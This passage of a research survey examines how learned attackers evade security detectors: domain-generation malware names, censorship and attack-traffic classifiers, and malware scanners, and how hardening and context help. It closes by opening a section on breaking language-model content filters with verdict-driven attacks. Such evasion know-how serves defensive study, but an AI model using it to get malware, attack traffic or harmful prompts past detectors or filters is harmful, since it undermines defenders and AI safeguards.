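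The choice of AUC makes the results harder to apply. A detector's detection rate never falls as its owner tolerates more false positives, so an average AUC of 52.5% means that the six detectors caught somewhere between none and about 53% of PKDGA's names at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For Suppobox, the range is from none to about 77%. The AUCs therefore don't show how much an operator would have gained by switching from Suppobox to PKDGA. The gain would have been almost nothing if the detectors already missed nearly all of Suppobox's names at that rate, but it could have been large if they caught three-quarters of them.

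While adjusting PKDGA's settings, Nie and colleagues also recorded its rewards, which rose from 0.92 to 0.99 and are closer to what an operator would want to know. If these are average verdicts, as the formulas imply, about 99% of the final generator's names passed. But the paper does not give the detector's false-positive rate at the threshold it used. If generated names had the same distribution of scores as real ones, the detector would flag the same share of both. Flagging 1% of generated names would then mean a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% that working detectors often use.

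This gap is common in the field. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense*, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez examined 32 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and found that most proposed defences ignored practical requirements such as a false-positive rate below 0.1%. They also found little public code and few standard datasets, which makes it difficult to compare different groups' generators.

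### A generator that used no feedback

*CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) did report results at 0.1%. (This is Claire Nie, not the Lihai Nie who led the work on PKDGA.) CharBot makes near-copies of popular domain names, much like the misspelt addresses fraudsters register to catch typing errors. It uses no machine learning and no information about the detector, not even its verdicts.

Peck and colleagues trained their detectors on a million popular domain names and a million generated by malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an LSTM caught 96.79% of ordinary generated names but only 5.58% of CharBot's. A random forest caught 85.72% of the ordinary generated names and 1.69% of CharBot's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which the researchers consider the highest that could still be useful, the LSTM caught only 15.50% of CharBot's names.

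CharBot took its names from the same Alexa list that the detectors had learned to treat as harmless, which might explain why it evaded them. To test this, the researchers trained the detectors on harmless names from real network traffic instead. The LSTM then caught 15.25% of CharBot's names at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the shared list explains part of CharBot's success but not most of it. With this training, the LSTM's detection rate for ordinary generated names fell to 81.98%.

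The researchers then retrained the original LSTM with 100,000 of CharBot's names added to its training data. They did the same with names from DeepDGA and from DeceptionDGA, which another group had designed using knowledge of the properties a detector measures. The table gives the LSTM's detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Generator | Before retraining | After retraining on that generator's names |
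|---|---|---|
| CharBot | 5.58% | 55.19% |
| DeceptionDGA | 4.02% | 40.29% |
| DeepDGA | 33.98% | 98.35% |

The paper also gives 98.35% for a false-positive rate of 1%, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Retraining almost certainly worked, though, because the LSTM that had learned its harmless names from real traffic also reached 94.51% on DeepDGA afterwards. DeepDGA was the only one of the three generators that relied on machine learning, and it was the easiest to catch once the LSTM had been retrained on examples of its output. This may be because a trained generator repeats patterns that another network can learn to recognise. CharBot names probably contain fewer such patterns because most of each name comes from a real one.

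Knowledge of the detector gave DeceptionDGA only a small advantage. It was designed to evade detectors such as FANCI, which rely on hand-picked properties of domain names. At a false-positive rate of 1%, FANCI caught 1.66% of DeceptionDGA's names and 3.05% of CharBot's. CharBot uses no knowledge of the detector, and about 97% of its names got through, so there was little room for improvement.

Peck and colleagues concluded that retraining was not a viable defence against CharBot. After retraining, the LSTM still missed about 45% of CharBot's names, and the random forest's detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose only from 1.69% to 1.84%. This conclusion is reasonable for blocking domains but too pessimistic for finding infected machines. If a machine tried 500 of CharBot's names, the original LSTM would flag about 28 of them and the retrained one about 276. At a false-positive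 rate of 0.1%, there would be only about a 39% chance of any false alarm among 500 harmless names. A defender who counts flags per machine could therefore spot the infection even with the original LSTM.

The researchers also considered flagging incoming names that closely resemble those on the list of popular names, but they estimated that CharBot could produce about 1.8 billion different names from 10,000 originals, and an operator could switch to another list. They thought detectors that rely on the name alone are inherently vulnerable, so they recommended context-aware detectors. Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (2019), in *MaskDGA*, made a similar recommendation after evading detectors by altering generated names without knowing the target's architecture or parameters.

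### How much the verdicts added

Nie and colleagues list CharBot among the existing zero-knowledge DGAs but did not include it in their experiments. CharBot would have been much harder to beat than Kraken, whose random letters look nothing like a normal domain name. A generator can do much better than Kraken just by learning to produce plausible names. To show that verdicts are valuable, PKDGA would have to do better than a generator like CharBot, which easily gets plausible names from a public list.

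The published figures don't show which of the two evades detectors better. CharBot's detection rates of 5.58% and 15.50% are consistent with an AUC anywhere from about 15% to 99%, depending on how the LSTM ranks the names it misses. CharBot might therefore look easy to detect by AUC, the measure Nie and colleagues used, even though about 94% of its names pass at the threshold that matters. The two groups also used different training data and different versions of the LSTM.

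Without any feedback, 94% of CharBot's names passed an unhardened detector, so perfect use of verdicts could have added at most another 6 percentage points. That gain would matter mainly for hiding infected machines, because 28 flagged names out of 500 still stand out. To remove that signal, the operator would have to reduce the share of flagged names to about the detector's false-positive rate, which training on verdicts might achieve.

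Verdicts are more useful to an attacker after the defender has retrained the detector. CharBot follows a fixed recipe, so it could not adapt when the LSTM's detection rate rose to 55%. PKDGA could learn from the retrained detector's verdicts and start to evade it again. This ability to recover is the best argument that feedback matters, and it holds even if PKDGA's first set of names is no better than CharBot's. However, PKDGA can recover only if it keeps receiving verdicts.

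It is unclear how large that supply would have to be. The start of training was probably easy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LSTM that Peck and colleagues used missed about 3% of ordinary generated names. If an untrained generator's names passed equally often, its first success would come after about 31 attempts on average, compared with 5,000 for a detector that catches 99.98%. The later stages would take far more attempts. Peck and colleagues checked whether anyone had registered the generated names, but only for 500 names from each generator, because they feared internet providers would block them for looking up more. At 90 to 180 verdicts per name, PKDGA would use up 500 verdicts on three to five names.

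These experiments also suggest that studies of content filters should compare attacks that use verdicts with simple rewordings made without feedback. If an attacker gets 90% of harmful prompts past a filter after thousands of verdicts, that is evidence of learning only if the simple rewordings do worse. For domain detectors, the value of verdicts depends largely on how far hardening can reduce the success of methods like CharBot. Peck and colleagues added a fixed set of evasive names to the training data, whereas Drichel and colleagues later hardened detectors with attacks that use the detectors' internal workings.

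## Tests on real traffic and hardened domain detectors

Domain detectors resist evasion better when trained on real network traffic, and hardening helps further. But neither measure stops an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and hardening did little against several generators not used in it. The most thorough evidence comes from a 2024 study by Drichel and colleagues, who hardened detectors with 32 attacks and then tested them on a large company's traffic.

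### Gaps in the earlier tests

They first reviewed 14 papers on evasive domain generators, including those on CharBot, Khaos and PKDGA. Only two used data from real networks, and the others relied on artificial data, usually lists of popular websites. Only two of the 14 stated a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

Five of the papers showed that an attack worked but did not harden a detector against it. Four hardened a detector and then tested it only against the attack they had used to harden it. The other five hardened a detector with one attack and tested it with one or two more. A detector in use has to handle every published attack and some unpublished ones, so these tests give little idea of how well it would perform.

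Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024), in *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, found similar problems in research on detection itself. They checked 38 papers against nine assumptions that must hold for the methods to work in practice, and concluded that most methods rest on a fragile basis. Lee and colleagues, citing that survey, add that most studies draw their training and test domain names from the same period, which hides how quickly a detector goes out of date.

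### Training on failed lookups

A detector that examines only failed lookups gets its harmless training examples from the failures that typing errors and outdated or faulty software cause on any network. In *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers*, Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues (2020) trained four name-only detectors on failed lookups from a German university's network and names from known malware. They then tested the detectors on 150,000 names from CharBot and 150,000 from DeceptionDGA. DeceptionDGA's designers had refined it over several rounds to exploit the properties that FANCI measures.

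At a false-positive rate of 1%, the four detectors caught between 98.1% and 99.0% of CharBot's names and over 99.9% of DeceptionDGA's. The table compares the LSTM's detection rates with those Peck and colleagues had measured for an LSTM trained on different harmless names.

| Harmless names used in training | CharBot, 1% false positives | CharBot, 0.1% | DeceptionDGA, 1% | DeceptionDGA, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
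| Popular websites | 15.5% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Successful lookups | 31.9% | 15.3% | 37.7% | 16.6% |
| Failed lookups | 98.6% | 80.8% | 99.95% | 80.6% |

The LSTM was the weakest of the four at the stricter rate. The other three caught 92% to 94% of CharBot's names and 94% to 99% of DeceptionDGA's. Surprisingly, FANCI did best against DeceptionDGA. The difference between the last row and the first two is very large, but the harmless names may not account for all of it, because the last row comes from a different group that used different malware in the training data.

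Training data matters this much because a detector learns only to separate the two sets of examples it receives. One trained on popular websites learns to classify names that resemble them, as CharBot's do, as harmless. DeceptionDGA's designers also used popular websites as their harmless examples. Failed lookups contain few such names, so resembling a popular website doesn't help against a detector trained on them. Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues point out that an attacker imitating the new harmless set would need failed lookups from a fairly large network. An attacker with enough verdicts might not need them, because the verdicts would gradually reveal which names the detector treats as harmless.

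These results are odd, though. Many harmless failed lookups are typing errors, and the names CharBot generates look like typing errors too. A detector that had really learned what harmless failures look like should have let many of CharBot's names through.

### Shortcuts behind the high scores

Drichel and Meyer later found a likely explanation by using tools that show how much each character contributes to a detector's decision. They examined a neural network trained on failed lookups from the same university. The harmless names in its training data averaged about seven dots, and the generated names about one, so the detector could score well by relying on a name's overall structure. After one trivial change, which required no knowledge of the detector, it missed 74% of the generated names it had previously caught. The LSTM and the CNN had similar weaknesses.

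The CharBot and DeceptionDGA names in the 2020 test had the simple structure of ordinary generated names. The detectors may have flagged them largely because of that structure. If so, an operator could have undone most of the improvement with the same trivial change.

To remove the shortcuts, Drichel and Meyer trained a detector only on the part of each name that an operator has to register, and used each part only once. In a test with equal numbers of harmless and generated names, the detection rate fell from 99.98% to 88.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.26% to 10.5%. Some of this drop in performance came from a harder test, because the harmless set no longer contained invalid names or many variations of the same name. The corrected detector did much better on a month of company traffic, where it caught about 67% to 78% of generated names at false-positive rates of 0.1% to 0.2%.

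The 2024 study gives a further reason to doubt the earlier success against DeceptionDGA. Drichel and colleagues tested the corrected detector on DeceptionDGA's published names, and it caught about 25% of them, compared with over 99% in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different training sets and probably different thresholds, but one would expect such a fall if the earlier detections had depended mostly on the shortcuts. The later test did not include CharBot.

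### Thirty-two attacks with full knowledge

For the hardening study, Drichel and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows how it works. The attacker starts with a working DGA and alters its names to get them past the detector. The altered names must be valid, mostly unregistered and mostly different from one another. Researchers in image recognition usually allow only changes too small for a person to notice. Drichel and colleagues set no such limit, because nobody reads the names that an infected machine looks up.

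The strongest known attacks on neural networks calculate tiny changes to numbers. A detector turns each character into a list of numbers, but the altered numbers almost never correspond to a real character. The researchers therefore devised six ways of converting them into valid names and paired each with five existing attacks, which gave 30 combinations. The other two attacks changed characters directly. They were HotFlip, which other researchers had developed for text classifiers, and a full-knowledge version of MaskDGA.

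Against unhardened detectors, 19 of the 32 attacks got nearly every name through. HotFlip succeeded 94% of the time by changing a single character. The weakest combinations got 10% to 15% of names through, because the underlying attack made such small changes that the conversion to real characters usually reversed them.

The researchers then hardened the detectors by adversarial training. Throughout training, the program attacked the current version of the detector, labelled the successful evasions as malicious and added them to the next batch of examples, so the attacks adapted as the detector changed. Training on altered names worked better in some cases and training on the altered numbers in others. Alternating between the two worked best overall.

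The table gives the share of names that passed the first of the study's five detectors. The first row is the average for all 32 attacks. The last four rows are for names that other researchers had published and that nobody had adapted to this detector.

| Attack or generator | Passed before hardening | Passed after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 full-knowledge attacks | 86% | 52% |
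| HotFlip | over 99% | 96% |
| MaskDGA with full knowledge | 99% | 77% |
| MaskDGA, published names | 78% | 48% |
| Khaos, published names | 79% | 80% |
| DeceptionDGA, published names | 74% | 74% |
| DeepDGA, published names | 25% | 18% |

The average after hardening is probably somewhat pessimistic. Training can settle on better or worse solutions, and in three of the five detectors it reached a solution that resisted some of the strongest attacks much better than this one did. Drichel and colleagues advise defenders to attack a detector again after hardening it, in case training has settled on a poor solution.

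They call the hardened detector remarkably robust against most of the attacks. This is too generous for blocking domains, since about half of the names passed and the operator needs only one. They argue that the highest rates matter less than they seem to, because an attacker with full knowledge and no limit on changes will eventually produce names that resemble harmless ones, and a detector should accept those. That is a fair point about the limits of any name-only detector, but the operator can use such a name as well as any other.

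The claim holds up better for finding infected machines. If an infected machine tries 500 names and HotFlip gets 96% of them past the hardened detector, the detector still flags 20. If the detector also flags 0.5% of harmless names, as Drichel and Meyer's did on company traffic, 500 harmless lookups would produce two or three flags. The infected machine would stand out, whereas the unhardened detector would have flagged about one of its names.

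This works only for DGAs that produce many names. Sidi and colleagues mention two botnets, Torpig and Matsnu, that generate at most three a day. At the same 96% evasion rate, a machine infected by either one would trigger about one flag every eight days.

### Attacks that hardening had left out

To test hardened detectors against unfamiliar attacks, Drichel and colleagues repeated the hardening many times, each time leaving out one group of attacks and then testing the detector against that group. For some groups, the omission made almost no difference. For one of the five number-based attacks, the average share of names that passed rose from 46% to 61%. HotFlip's share rose from 96% to 99%, and full-knowledge MaskDGA's rose from 77% to 92%.

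These tests probably overstate how well hardening works against new attacks, because most of the 32 attacks closely resemble others in the set. When the researchers left out one number-based attack, four similar ones remained. The published names are a more demanding test, and hardening did nothing to stop those from Khaos or DeceptionDGA. It did help against the published MaskDGA names, but mainly because the hardening included the full-knowledge version of MaskDGA. Before hardening, 78% of those names passed. Hardening reduced that to 48%, but only to 71% when the full-knowledge version was left out.

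MaskDGA also shows how well transfer can work without any verdicts from the target. Sidi and colleagues trained a substitute detector on public data, altered malware's domain names to fool it, and then tried the altered names on four other detectors. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 97.7% to 49.5%. Retraining on evasive names helped only partly. Against the unhardened detector in the 2024 study, transfer got 78% of the names through, and full knowledge of the detector added only about 21 percentage points.

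Hardening reduced evasion by two attacks that were not used in it, which is a much more encouraging result for defenders. Drichel and colleagues examined the successful evasions and found two more shortcuts in the corrected detector that Drichel and Meyer's tools had missed. They built a simple attack around each shortcut, and neither attack needed access to the detector. Before hardening, 99.9% of names from the first attack and 96.0% from the second got through. After hardening, 40.0% and 2.4% did.

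These results suggest that hardening mostly stops detectors from relying on accidental regularities. Many attacks exploit the same few regularities, so training against some attacks also stops others. Names from a generator that imitates real ones, such as Khaos, depend less on these regularities, which may be why hardening made no difference to their detection.

### Performance on a company's traffic

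The same study also tested whether hardening makes a detector worse at its ordinary job, as researchers in several other fields have found. The researchers trained the detectors on data that ended in November 2017. They then tested them on 373 million harmless failed lookups recorded 17 months later, in April 2019, at the German engineering company Siemens, along with names that 46 DGAs generated that month. The Siemens network was new to the detectors.

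Hardening did not reduce accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average detection rate was 73.3% for the hardened detectors and 69.0% for the unhardened ones. At 1%, the rates were 91.5% and 89.5%. The hardened detectors cannot have gained by flagging domains indiscriminately, because each comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed. Drichel and colleagues suggest that the evasive examples kept the detectors from fitting their training data too closely.

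The tests also included 27 DGAs that had appeared since the detectors were trained. Hardening raised the average detection rate for these from 75.8% to 80.5%, but about half of the gain came from a single DGA, whose detection rate rose from 33% to nearly 100%. The rates for five of the 27 remained below 35%, and the detectors missed almost all names from one of those five.

Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues had earlier run their own detector on a recording from the same company. It flagged about 69,000 different names in a month. Nearly 14,000 came from known DGAs and almost 6,000 from sources missing from the public lists, including six apparently unknown DGAs. The remaining 49,000 or so were false alarms. The false-positive rate was only 0.18%, but more than 70% of the flags were wrong, so the researchers recommend raising an alert only when one machine exceeds a set number of flagged names.

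### What remains untested about verdicts

Drichel and colleagues include PKDGA in their review but did not run it, so their study does not show how a generator trained on verdicts would do against a hardened detector. Nie and colleagues had tested PKDGA only against detectors trained with popular websites as the harmless examples, the same kind of training that made CharBot look almost undetectable.

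The other results still help estimate how well PKDGA would do. Names from Khaos and DeceptionDGA, which nobody had adapted to the hardened detector, passed it about three-quarters of the time or more. The best full-knowledge attack reached 96%. If verdicts are nearly as useful as full knowledge, as they were in PKDGA's own tests, PKDGA should come close to 96% with unlimited verdicts. With a limited number, it might do no better than Khaos.

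Such a generator could start learning against hardened detectors without much difficulty. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the hardened detectors missed 26.7% of ordinary generated names on the company's traffic. If an untrained generator's names passed equally often, the first success would come after about four attempts on average. A stricter threshold that raised the false-positive rate to 1% would increase that average only to about 12. A detector that really caught 99.98% of generated names would delay the first success far longer, but the detectors that scored this well did so partly through shortcuts.

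### Context instead of hardening

Peck and colleagues had recommended giving detectors information from outside the domain name, and some of them helped test the idea in *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information*. The study trained detectors on successful lookups and gave some of the detectors data from the DNS response. The better of the two name-only detectors caught 8% of CharBot's names. A random forest caught 3.8% from the name alone, 1.7% from the response data alone, and 20% from both.

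Context more than doubled the best detection rate, but four out of five names still went undetected. The test also somewhat favoured the defender. Nobody had seen CharBot in real use, so the researchers attached response data from other generated domains to its names. This assumes that an operator who disguises the names would still host the server the way existing botnets do. Response data is harder to manipulate than a name, but the operator still chooses where to put the server and how long others may store its address.

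Retraining on CharBot's own names had raised the LSTM's detection rate much more, from about 6% to 55%. But it requires examples of the attack, and in the 2024 study, hardening with other attacks did not help against Khaos or DeceptionDGA. Response data helped against CharBot even though the detector had never seen a CharBot name. Hardening and context can therefore complement each other, since hardening can remove shortcuts in how a detector judges names and context can provide evidence that the name lacks.

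Combining two detectors that read only the name is less promising. Drichel and Meyer had proposed running the corrected detector alongside one that reads the full name, partly because a disagreement between them might reveal an evasion attempt. Drichel and colleagues adapted their attacks to target both detectors at once and reliably evaded them.

The most useful context may be a record of which machine looked up which names, because it lets a defender add up weak evidence. Lee and colleagues object that the expected burst of failed lookups does not always come. Some malware uses its DGA only after its main server has gone down. Some operators register names long before using them, and a DGA that produces only a few names a day may cause no failed lookups, because the operator can afford to register every name.

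Their own 2026 detector, DRIFT, therefore reads only the name. It combines a neural network that reads single characters with one that reads fragments of words, and both first learn the general structure of domain names by restoring hidden or shuffled pieces. After training on data from 2017 to 2019, DRIFT reached an F1 score of about 96.5% on names from 2020 to 2025, including names from 83 malware families that were new to it. That is a strong result for a detector up to six years out of date, but the published figures for several versions of DRIFT imply that they flagged roughly 4% of harmless names, about 40 times a common target for deployed detectors.

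Other researchers use large language models, as in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection* (2024). A model could also look at many names together, since a list may share a theme even if the operator has made each name look harmless. *Gravity Falls* (2026) compares detection tools on domains used in spearphishing (fraud aimed at chosen victims) through mobile devices. It reports that Claude was fairly good at spotting a common theme across four groups of these domains.

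## Learned evasion of traffic and malware detectors

Training on verdicts also works against network traffic detectors, where success rates have passed 90%. Results against malware detectors are more mixed. The first learned attacks did barely better than random changes, and later ones gained a clear advantage only after researchers redesigned the learning method.

### Getting past a simulated censor

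Some governments block tools that let people reach banned websites. The tools encrypt their traffic, but a classifier can still recognize it from the sizes and timing of the packets. In *Amoeba*, Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) trained a reinforcement learner to reshape this traffic. Amoeba handles one packet at a time and can pad, split or delay it. After each packet, it receives the classifier's verdict, allow or block, on the connection so far. Its reward falls when it adds data or delay, which keeps the connection usable.

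The researchers recorded visits to popular websites with and without two anti-censorship tools: Tor, which relays traffic through a chain of computers, and V2Ray, which hides it inside ordinary encrypted connections. Six classifiers, three of them neural networks, recognised each tool's traffic with at least 99% accuracy. Amoeba trained against each classifier separately and got 87.5% to 99.4% of the test connections past it, averaging about 94%. The neural networks gave most of these connections scores typical of harmless traffic, so a slightly stricter threshold would have caught few of them.

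Liu and colleagues also ran three full-knowledge attacks on the neural networks. These succeeded 93%, 84% and 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% for Amoeba. Verdicts were therefore about as useful as full knowledge, as they had been for PKDGA. But Amoeba usually added more data than the other attacks and interacted with the classifiers two to ten times as often. The researchers did not compare it with random changes, so the 94% does not show how much of its success came from learning.

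Amoeba's disguise required a lot of extra data. In eleven of the twelve tests, padding made up 39% to 65% of the data sent. At 65%, a user sends almost three times as much data as before. Delays were less of a problem and never exceeded about 10% of total time.

Attacks transferred mainly between classifiers of similar design, such as the two based on decision trees. In the one test with little padding (about 8%), Amoeba's traffic evaded an LSTM but did not reliably evade other classifiers. The same pattern had appeared with Khaos's domain names.

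### How much feedback Amoeba needed

Amoeba normally trained on about 300,000 verdicts. When Liu and colleagues withheld 90% of them at random, leaving about 30,000, it still succeeded 79% of the time on average. Its success rate fell by about 7 percentage points against the tree-based classifiers and 16.5 points against the other four. The tree-based classifiers use summary statistics of a connection, so feedback on any single packet matters less.

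A real censor might provide even less feedback than this test, in which verdicts arrived at random points during each connection. Some censors decide only when a connection ends. The Tor connections averaged about 25 packets before Amoeba reshaped them, so one verdict per connection would be about 4% of the normal feedback, well below the 10% tested. A single verdict at the end also does not show which packet caused the block, the same problem that PKDGA had with finished domain names.

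Withholding feedback also did not make Amoeba's training less conspicuous, because it still generated 300,000 packets, all of which a real censor could have examined.

The censors were classifiers on the researchers' own machines, which always returned a clear answer. Real users would have to infer the verdict from whether a connection kept working, and failed attempts could get their addresses blocked. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls many addresses on both sides of the censor. They acknowledge that a censor could retrain its classifier on Amoeba's traffic, and that Amoeba would then need retraining.

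Speed is another obstacle. Amoeba took about 0.37 milliseconds to decide on each packet, but about two-thirds of the gaps between packets were shorter than that. The researchers suggest storing successful traffic patterns in advance and fitting real data into them. When they tried this with Tor, padding rose to 61% to 76% of the data sent, and delays took up 38% to 63% of the total time.

### Attack traffic and a random baseline

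Zixuan Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, compared a learner with random changes. (Haoyu Liu, who led the work on Amoeba, is a different researcher.) The paper's system, NetMasquerade, disguises attack traffic, including floods of requests and botnet communications. The detectors judge packet sizes and timing, and NetMasquerade's only feedback is whether its traffic got through.

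The researchers tested twelve kinds of attack against six detectors. Random changes to timing succeeded 16% of the time on average. Adding random packets raised this to 47%, and NetMasquerade reached 97% with a similar number of changes. Amoeba, retrained for the same tests, averaged between 65% and 96% depending on the detector. It also needs the receiver to reassemble its packets, which people evading censorship can arrange but an attacker cannot expect from a victim.

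The 50-point advantage over random changes came partly from a model of ordinary traffic, not from verdicts alone. NetMasquerade trains this model on more than a million harmless connections before it contacts a detector. The model determines what each change looks like, and the reinforcement learner only chooses where to make it. The random baselines had no such model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that removing or replacing either the model or the learner significantly reduced success.

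Information about harmless traffic probably also explains why NetMasquerade needed so few verdicts. Against one detector, it reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 test connections, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Training usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 connections. Random changes got past this detector 39% of the time, so the learner probably received a useful mix of passes and blocks from the start.

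NetMasquerade also tolerated some false verdicts. Its success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average when 5% of the verdicts were wrong, and it fell further but did not collapse when 30% were wrong. The researchers argue that the attack makes too few test connections to trigger alarms in mainstream products, but they replayed recorded traffic and did not try the attack on any real system.

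### Malware learners that barely beat random changes

Malware is harder to disguise because the edited program still has to run. In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (2017), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner a set of changes to Windows programs that were meant to preserve their function. (Hyrum Anderson had also led the work on DeepDGA.) The researchers used their own detector, which judged files without running them. One version of the learner received only the detector's verdicts, and another received its scores.

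The researchers trained both versions for up to 100,000 rounds, then tested them on 200 new malware files. The version that saw verdicts evaded the detector 16% of the time, the one that saw scores 14%, and random changes 13%. The gap between 16% and 13% is about six files, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that scores did not help because the learner favored small immediate improvements over eventual evasion.

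*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a fuller test with the same software. On four groups of malware, the learner succeeded between 10% and 24% of the time and beat random changes by only one to three percentage points. The researchers also submitted the modified files to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. Random changes led to fewer detections than the learner's changes in three of the four groups. In the general malware group, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the learner's changes and to 16 after random ones.

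Some of these evasions would have been useless to an attacker. When ten of the disguised files were run in the 2018 study, two no longer worked properly. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that over 60% of files failed or behaved differently after a single change by the same editing software. In the 2018 study, hardening the detector reduced the learner's success on ransomware from 12% to 8%, but the editing software had left recognisable traces in the files. The hardened detector may have learned to detect those traces instead of malware, a shortcut much like the ones in domain detectors.

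### Simpler learners and better credit

*MAB-Malware* replaced deep reinforcement learning with a much simpler method. It counts how often each kind of change has succeeded or failed and favours those that have succeeded more often. After each evasion, it removes unnecessary changes so that it records a success only for the ones that were needed. It also reuses inserted material that has worked before.

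Using only verdicts, this method evaded two research detectors, MalConv 97.7% of the time and EMBER 74.4% of the time. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best attempts, reached 63.6% and 50.0% with the same feedback. The software from the 2017 study had the lowest rates, and switching off its learner made little difference. The three programs used different sets of changes, which could explain part of the gap between them. But when the simple learner and random choice used the same set, the learner still clearly did better, while a more elaborate tree search barely beat random choice.

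The learner's advantage over random changes was smaller against three commercial antivirus products. On two of them, it was 8 to 9 percentage points. On the third, the learner made faster progress at first, but both ended with almost the same success rate. The paper suggests that this product may rely less on machine learning. If so, random changes may be enough to break many of its fixed rules.

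As with traffic, evasions transferred better between similar detectors. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) tested files that MAB-Malware had disguised. Of the files disguised to evade one EMBER detector, 47% also evaded a current EMBER model, compared with 28% of those disguised to evade MalConv. The comparison is rough because the two sets of files were made from different malware.

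A learned attack can have a high success rate and still do little better than random changes. In *MERLIN* (2022), one reinforcement-learning algorithm evaded three research detectors 100%, 98% and 67% of the time. A second algorithm raised the lowest of these rates to 74.2% and the rate against a commercial antivirus product from 30% to 70%. But when McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) adapted the first algorithm to Android malware in *REPLICANT*, it succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for random changes.

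### Practising on a substitute

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed Replicant, a system that learns which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious Android app and when to submit the result. It learns by attacking a substitute detector that the attacker has trained on separate data, and it receives only that detector's verdicts. The real target also returns only verdicts and accepts up to twenty submissions per app. Replicant does not learn from the target. If the target flags an app, Replicant keeps changing it.

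The researchers tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, which could differ in design, features and the year of their training data. The table compares Replicant with other methods that used the same set of changes. "Matched" means the substitute and target differed only in their training examples.

| Method | Success, matched | Success, all combinations | Average submissions, all combinations |
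|---|---|---|---|
| Replicant | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Best earlier reinforcement learner | 89.8% | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| Success counts, as in *MAB-Malware* | 85.6% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Step-by-step search using the substitute's scores | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| First algorithm from *MERLIN* | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.3 |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Across all combinations, Replicant beat random changes by about 19 percentage points, and a method using simple success counts beat them by about 12. The remaining difference may partly reflect the amount of training, since Replicant trained on 25,000 attempts and MERLIN's algorithm on only 1,000. The comparison therefore does not isolate the quality of the algorithms.

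The researchers also tested ordinary transfer, in which the attacker disguises an app against the substitute and then submits it to the target. This worked 43.3% of the time, and they conclude that a learned strategy transfers much better than individual disguised apps. But they allowed the strategy up to twenty submissions and the disguised app only one. Even random changes did better than the disguised app when given twenty submissions. The strategy needed about three submissions on average to overtake the disguised app, so it would lose its advantage against a target that allowed only one or two.

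These detectors were also fairly weak. Those trained on data from 2021 missed about 64% of undisguised malware from 2022, and the evasion tests used only malware that every detector had caught. On malware from the same year as the target's training data, Replicant succeeded 70.0% of the time and random changes 46.2%. On malware from three years later, the rates were 95.4% and 87.6%. As a detector goes out of date, an attacker gains less from learning because random changes usually work.

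Hardening helped only against the changes it covered. A full-knowledge version of Replicant evaded detectors 9.9% of the time when hardening had covered every change the attacker could make. When detectors were hardened with only half of the changes, the attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use the full set. Domain detectors showed a similar weakness against generators left out of their hardening, but the difference was much smaller.

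### What learning added over simpler search

Reinforcement learning sometimes does much better than random search, but a published success rate rarely shows how much better. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security, 15 of them on evasive inputs. They looked for eleven common flaws and found an average of 5.8 per paper. They warn that such flaws make it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the learning method or from a simplified test.

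Random baselines help to separate the two. In the matched Android tests, random changes evaded the hardest detector only 16.8% of the time, while Replicant evaded it 90.2% of the time. The gain was smallest against a detector that random changes already evaded 81.6% of the time and Replicant evaded 98.7% of the time. Learning therefore helps most where random changes usually fail but still succeed often enough for the learner to find out what works.

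However, learning does not always help much when random changes rarely succeed. Random changes also failed most of the time in the 2017 study, and learning added almost nothing. MAB-Malware's results suggest that the 2017 learner failed to identify which of its many changes had caused an evasion. Even a simple method can do much better if it identifies those changes accurately and reuses them.

Learning can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learner to evade image classifiers. During training, its success rate rose by up to 13.2% and its average number of queries per attack fell by up to 16.9%. These gains are useful to someone who attacks many inputs, but they are far smaller than NetMasquerade's advantage over random changes.

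A defender's ability to limit an attacker's learning depends on where the attacker practises. In tests, Amoeba used at least 30,000 verdicts from its target and NetMasquerade usually used 1,000 to 2,000, so a strict limit on verdicts would have interrupted their training. Replicant trained on a substitute detector that the attacker owned, where no provider could limit it. Its success rate fell on unfamiliar targets, but only to 73.0%, even when the substitute differed from the target in design, features and year.

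## Tests of language-model content filters

Content filters are much harder to get past than a language model's own refusals, but skilled testers have broken almost every version they worked on for long enough. Developers ran most of the published tests on their own filters, and the testers usually had more information than the filter's verdict. No published test appears to show how much reinforcement learning on a filter's verdicts alone would improve on simpler attacks.

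### Training a filter from written rules

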